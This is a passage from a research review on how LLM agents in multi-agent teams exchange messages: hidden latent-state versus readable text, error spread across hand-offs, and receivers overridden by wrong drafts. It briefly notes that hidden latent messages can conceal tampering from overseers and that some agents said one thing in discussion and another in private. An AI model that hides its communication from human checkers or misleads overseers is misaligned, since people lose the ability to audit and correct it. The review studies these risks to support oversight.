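In Mou and colleagues' system, HyLaT, an agent sends its reasoning as six arrays of numbers and its answer as text. In debates between three Llama-3.2-1B agents, HyLaT used 72 tokens and 1.5 seconds per question, compared with 1,247 tokens and 13.2 seconds in ordinary language. Part of the saving came from training, since agents trained on the same data but communicating only in text used 505 tokens and 5.5 seconds. They were also slightly more accurate than HyLaT, at 58.4% compared with 57.8%.

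HyLaT's agents have to train together, and Mou and colleagues tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters. In the debates, every agent saw the whole question, so the results provide little evidence about whether internal states are a good way to pass on private information.

### Whether people need to read the messages

In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary language is a poor medium for machines. Many different internal states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver can't reconstruct the sender's state, and errors may build up over the conversation. Liu estimates that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal state can hold more than 40,000.

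But a receiver rarely needs the sender's whole state. B needs only one bit to choose between the kitchen and the bedroom. The case for sending internal states is stronger when a sender can't easily put its evidence into words, or when two copies of a model have to exchange a lot of material quickly.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language helps people supervise agents. It also helps people find faults. CoBel-World's developers could trace one failure to a mistaken belief about where a bed was, because the messages and beliefs were in English. Arrays of numbers would have given them much less evidence. Liu describes evidence that someone who checks only the visible text can miss tampering with a hidden cache. Mixed messages like HyLaT's have the same weakness, since the readable answer doesn't reveal what the hidden part contains.

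However, readable messages help only if someone reads them, and a large team of agents may produce far more than anyone can check. The messages can also mislead, as when Mansuri and colleagues' agents backed the majority in discussion but not in private. A designer who gives up readable messages may therefore lose less oversight than it seems, particularly when software can check the results.

A compact notation can still be readable. A simple program can turn a TRON record or one of GenCoord's proposals back into sentences without calling a model. Shorthand that a model develops in training is harder to translate because it has no dictionary, which is why Optima rewards messages that still resemble normal language. No one can yet reliably translate internal states. A designer could use them only for intermediate work between copies of one model, and require text for anything a person may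 later have to check, such as a commitment or the evidence for an irreversible action.

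## Does structure stop errors from spreading?

Readable messages help people find errors, but an error may have passed through several agents before anyone looks. Designers often recommend structured messages as protection, but they tend to merge three different claims: that structure preserves correct content, that it corrects wrong content, and that it makes errors easier to locate. A format that preserves content accurately also preserves any errors in it.

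### Twelve facts and six hand-offs

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested how well facts survive when one agent after another rewrites them. Each test began with a brief of twelve invented facts, such as who owned a ticket, how many days remained, or what the team must not do. An agent rewrote the brief and passed it on, and the next agent saw only that message. After six hand-offs, Zeng checked what was left. The agents used one of five formats:

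- free prose;
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes verbatim;
- JSON with six fixed keys, such as "people" and "quantities";
- triples, which give each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object;
- key-value lines, with no fixed set of keys.

Zeng ran the test with a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and with a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-1.5B. DeepSeek used each message to answer twelve questions, and a program scored the message by comparing the answers with the original facts. Another program searched the message for each fact's exact wording.

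When DeepSeek passed on the messages, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. Most of the small loss occurred when the first agent converted the brief. Prose with the one-sentence instruction kept every fact using 143 tokens a message, 26% fewer than JSON, which used 194 and kept 99.8%. With private reasoning included, the difference grew to about 63%, because DeepSeek reasoned about four times as long before writing JSON.

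The small model lost far more. The share of facts that its messages still contained word for word was:

| Format | After one hand-off | After six |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with the instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Key-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% |

JSON lost more than either kind of prose at the first hand-off, but it lost the least afterwards. On the question-based score, its gap behind prose with the instruction shrank from 16.2 points to 6.3 over five hand-offs. At that rate, JSON would score higher after nine or ten hand-offs, but Zeng didn't test chains that long.

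Zeng suggests that JSON drifted less because its fixed keys give every fact a stable place. Key-value lines had a similar initial loss on the question-based score and then drifted three times as much as JSON, so structure in general doesn't explain the difference. But JSON was the only format with fixed keys, so the difference may instead come from the model having seen a lot of JSON in training. An agent that only passes facts on doesn't need to rewrite them, because software can copy the record unchanged.

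Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a larger effect. They passed claims through five agents running on open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and asked each agent for a "concise verified summary". With plain text, 62.7% of the claims kept their meaning when all five agents used the same model, and 31.3% did when each used a different one. With a JSON record of the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history, the figures were 97.0% and 95.7%. Cao and Dou didn't test the fields separately. Agents are also more likely to copy a claim into a field for its text than into a summary, so the other fields may have contributed little.

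The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted the claims in this test. With plain text and five different models, 20.7% of the final versions contradicted the original claim, though some of those versions may have been right. The record cut this to 2.1%. Since this means it preserved unsupported claims, its benefit to a reader is the label that marks them as unsupported. That label can also be lost, as the Mistral agent in the mixed team kept the whole record only 64.6% of the time.

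### Why no format could repair a wrong name

Zeng also planted errors in the small model's messages. After the third hand-off, a program replaced an owner's name, for example changing Felix Okafor to Hassan Petrov wherever it appeared. The agents then passed on both the altered and the unaltered message three more times. This was possible in only 164 of the 200 chains because the name was already missing from the other 36.

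The wrong name survived in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, about as often as the right name survived in the unaltered copies (86% to 100%). The error had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts, though the test was too small to rule out a loss of up to 13 points in free prose.

No format could have restored the right name. "Hassan Petrov" is a valid entry under "people", and nothing else in the message depended on who the owner was. An agent needs something to compare a claim with before it can correct it. Two copies that disagree reveal an error but not which copy is wrong, while three allow a majority vote. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of corruption, at least two would be wrong only

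3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of the time. But three copies in one message aren't independent when the same model rewrites all of them, and they are all wrong if the original observer was mistaken. The overlap between agents' observations that makes many messages redundant is therefore also what lets a team catch mistakes.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, show how much correction depends on a second source. They deliberately damaged messages in teams of agents doing web, office and programming tasks. In one test, software checked the evidence in each message and fetched it again if it found a fault. All 18 runs with corrupted evidence succeeded with this protection, and none did without it. None succeeded when the same fault also corrupted the replacement. New evidence also helps in debates. Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents retrieve documents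 cut failures on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

Structure can still help a team notice some faults. When Zhou and colleagues removed required evidence but left the message readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures showed no immediate sign. A program with a list of required fields can catch a missing one at once, but not a plausible wrong name.

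### Finding where an error began

Zeng calls structured messages "error-localizing", meaning that an error stays confined to one fact. The relay study didn't test whether people or software can find that fact more easily.

The closest evidence comes from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), which tested ways to identify the decisive mistake in 1,228 failed runs. A model that read the whole log picked the right step 52.0% of the time, averaged over five sets of runs. In separate tests on four of those sets, adding a map of which steps relied on which changed accuracy by −0.3 to +3.5 points. Adding an audit of how agents had used what they received raised it by another 2.4 to 3.4 points. The full system averaged 57.6%, so it still missed more than two fifths of the mistakes.

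One of their examples shows why recording a source isn't enough. A program correctly calculated that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but an agent then reported Honolulu and Quincy. A source field would have led back to the correct result, but someone would still have had to compare it with the report to find the error. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), existing systems often record sources or tool calls, but few connect those records to individual claims as they pass between agents.

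### Messages that override correct answers

A receiver with good evidence should be able to reject a wrong message. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One agent drafted an answer, and a receiver got the draft along with material from which it could work out the answer itself, such as the relevant passages or a database description. They ran five receivers, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on five benchmarks, with and without the draft. They counted a receiver as able to answer a question alone if it answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the draft.

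Seeing the draft turned 297 of 2,667 such answers (11.1%) wrong. The rate was highest for Kimi K2.6 on database queries, at 32%. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined (94%), the receiver had copied the draft's specific wrong answer. These agents had all the information they needed, as did the receivers that failed to use complete messages.

Several controls support the conclusion that the draft's content caused the errors:

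- When the researchers rewrote correct drafts on HotpotQA to support a wrong answer, the receiver's score fell from 96.0 to 57.0. Without any draft it was 90.8.
- Labelling the draft as unverified tool output, or removing its label, made no detectable difference on HotpotQA.
- Letting the receiver answer before it saw the draft didn't protect it.
- A second attempt without the draft rarely did harm. On database queries, GPT-4o mini went from right to wrong 17 times with the draft and twice without it.
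- More lenient scoring reduced the number of overrides but didn't eliminate them.

Telling receivers to put the evidence first didn't help, and step-by-step reasoning helped only some of them. When asked which of two directors was from the US, DeepSeek wrote that the draft "oddly picks" the one born in Hong Kong, then chose the same director "for consistency".

Removing wrong drafts recovered part of the loss. On database queries, GPT-4o mini gained 10.9 points when the researchers removed drafts that were wrong, and lost 20.7 when they removed drafts that were right. If a share p of the removed drafts are wrong, filtering pays only when

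10.9p > 20.7(1 − p),

which means that p must exceed about 66%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where most drafts were right, the gain was 1.7 points and the loss 25.4, so p must exceed 94%.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the detector, 91.8% of the drafts it flagged on database queries were wrong, and removing them raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, only 35% of the flagged drafts were wrong, and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.0%. Both changes are small for tests of 150 and 120 questions. Giving the flagged questions to a different model without the draft worked better, raising accuracy to 49.3% on database queries and 76.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, though part of that gain came from using stronger models.

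### When silence is better than a free message

Gong and colleagues found that receiving a draft changed the accuracy of receivers with their own evidence by an average of −0.6 points across comparisons, with a margin of error that includes zero. The help and the harm roughly cancelled, so the extra tokens did not improve accuracy on average.

Whether a free message has positive or negative value depends on both agents. Let r be the probability that the sender is right and a the probability that the receiver would be right alone. Let f be the chance that a right message fixes a wrong answer, and o the chance that a wrong message overrides a right one. If the two agents' errors are independent, the message changes the receiver's chance of being right by

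r(1 − a)f − (1 − r)ao.

Suppose r is 0.8, f is 0.8 and o is 0.4. For a receiver that would be right half the time without the message, the message changes accuracy by 0.32 − 0.04 = 0.28. For one that would be right 90% of the time, the change is 0.064 − 0.072 = −0.008, so the sender should message only the first receiver.

A gate that tests only whether a message is relevant and new will let errors through, because a false claim is usually new to the receiver. The gate also needs to estimate how reliable the sender is and how good the receiver's own evidence is. For example, Robot A should be less likely to report an uncertain sighting of the medicine box if Robot B has just searched that room.

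The receiver can also choose which messages to use. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, found that 5.7% of messages to Qwen3-4B corrected its answer and 1.2% made a right answer wrong. Their system uses changes in the receiver's internal activations to predict which combination of messages, if any, will help. This can prevent harm, but it requires access to the model's internals and doesn't reduce the computation spent on reading, because the receiver has to process every combination (eight for three messages).

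### Fields for checking a message

A source field could separate independent observations from repeats, but models don't use it reliably. Name tags misled the models in Imel and colleagues' study, and the receivers in Gong and colleagues' study followed a draft whatever its label. Software could make better use of the field by counting each observation only once. A digital signature proves only who sent a claim, so the claim could still be false. *PCM* (2026) proposes attaching evidence recorded by a party other than the agent. For the robots, this could be a camera log that A can't edit.

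The case for recording the time of observation is mostly theoretical. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) argues that agents may agree only because they all hold old information. Chu and colleagues recorded a practical example in MASBench. An agent at a warehouse saw that there was no room for sand, but it trusted its team's earlier report, blamed a "sync lag", and tried to unload four units. A program that compared the times could have favoured the newer observation, though none of these studies tests a time field on its own.

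Researchers have tested confidence fields more, with mixed results. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes DebUnc, which attaches the sender's uncertainty to each message so that receivers can discount unreliable ones. But agents may ignore or misuse such a score, so *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains them to report a calibrated score from 0 to 10 and to respond to it properly. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), models changed their answers more readily when their opponent was more confident, and neither model reported confidence below 60%. A confidence field could help an error spread between models like these.

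Evidence is the most useful field, provided that it is independent of the sender's conclusion. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) studied a model that read agents' reports to decide who had caused a fault. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the model blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases in one set of tests and 62.6% in another. Deleting the field for the agents' conclusions while keeping their observations showed that this field caused the errors.

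A message to a checking agent should therefore contain the evidence but not the conclusion. Sending the conclusion later wouldn't be safe either, since Gong and colleagues' receivers abandoned correct answers even when they had answered first. The conclusion is more likely to be worth including when the receiver can't work out the answer alone.

These fields also use tokens. In the earlier example of four agents and ten rounds, adding 20 tokens to each 200-token message would add 14,400 tokens of reading. Software could instead store the source, time and evidence, put a short record number in the message, and retrieve the details only when a check fails. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar method and found that, in runs without faults, refetching evidence only after a failed check used 13% to 15% fewer web requests than always refetching it, with the same success rate.
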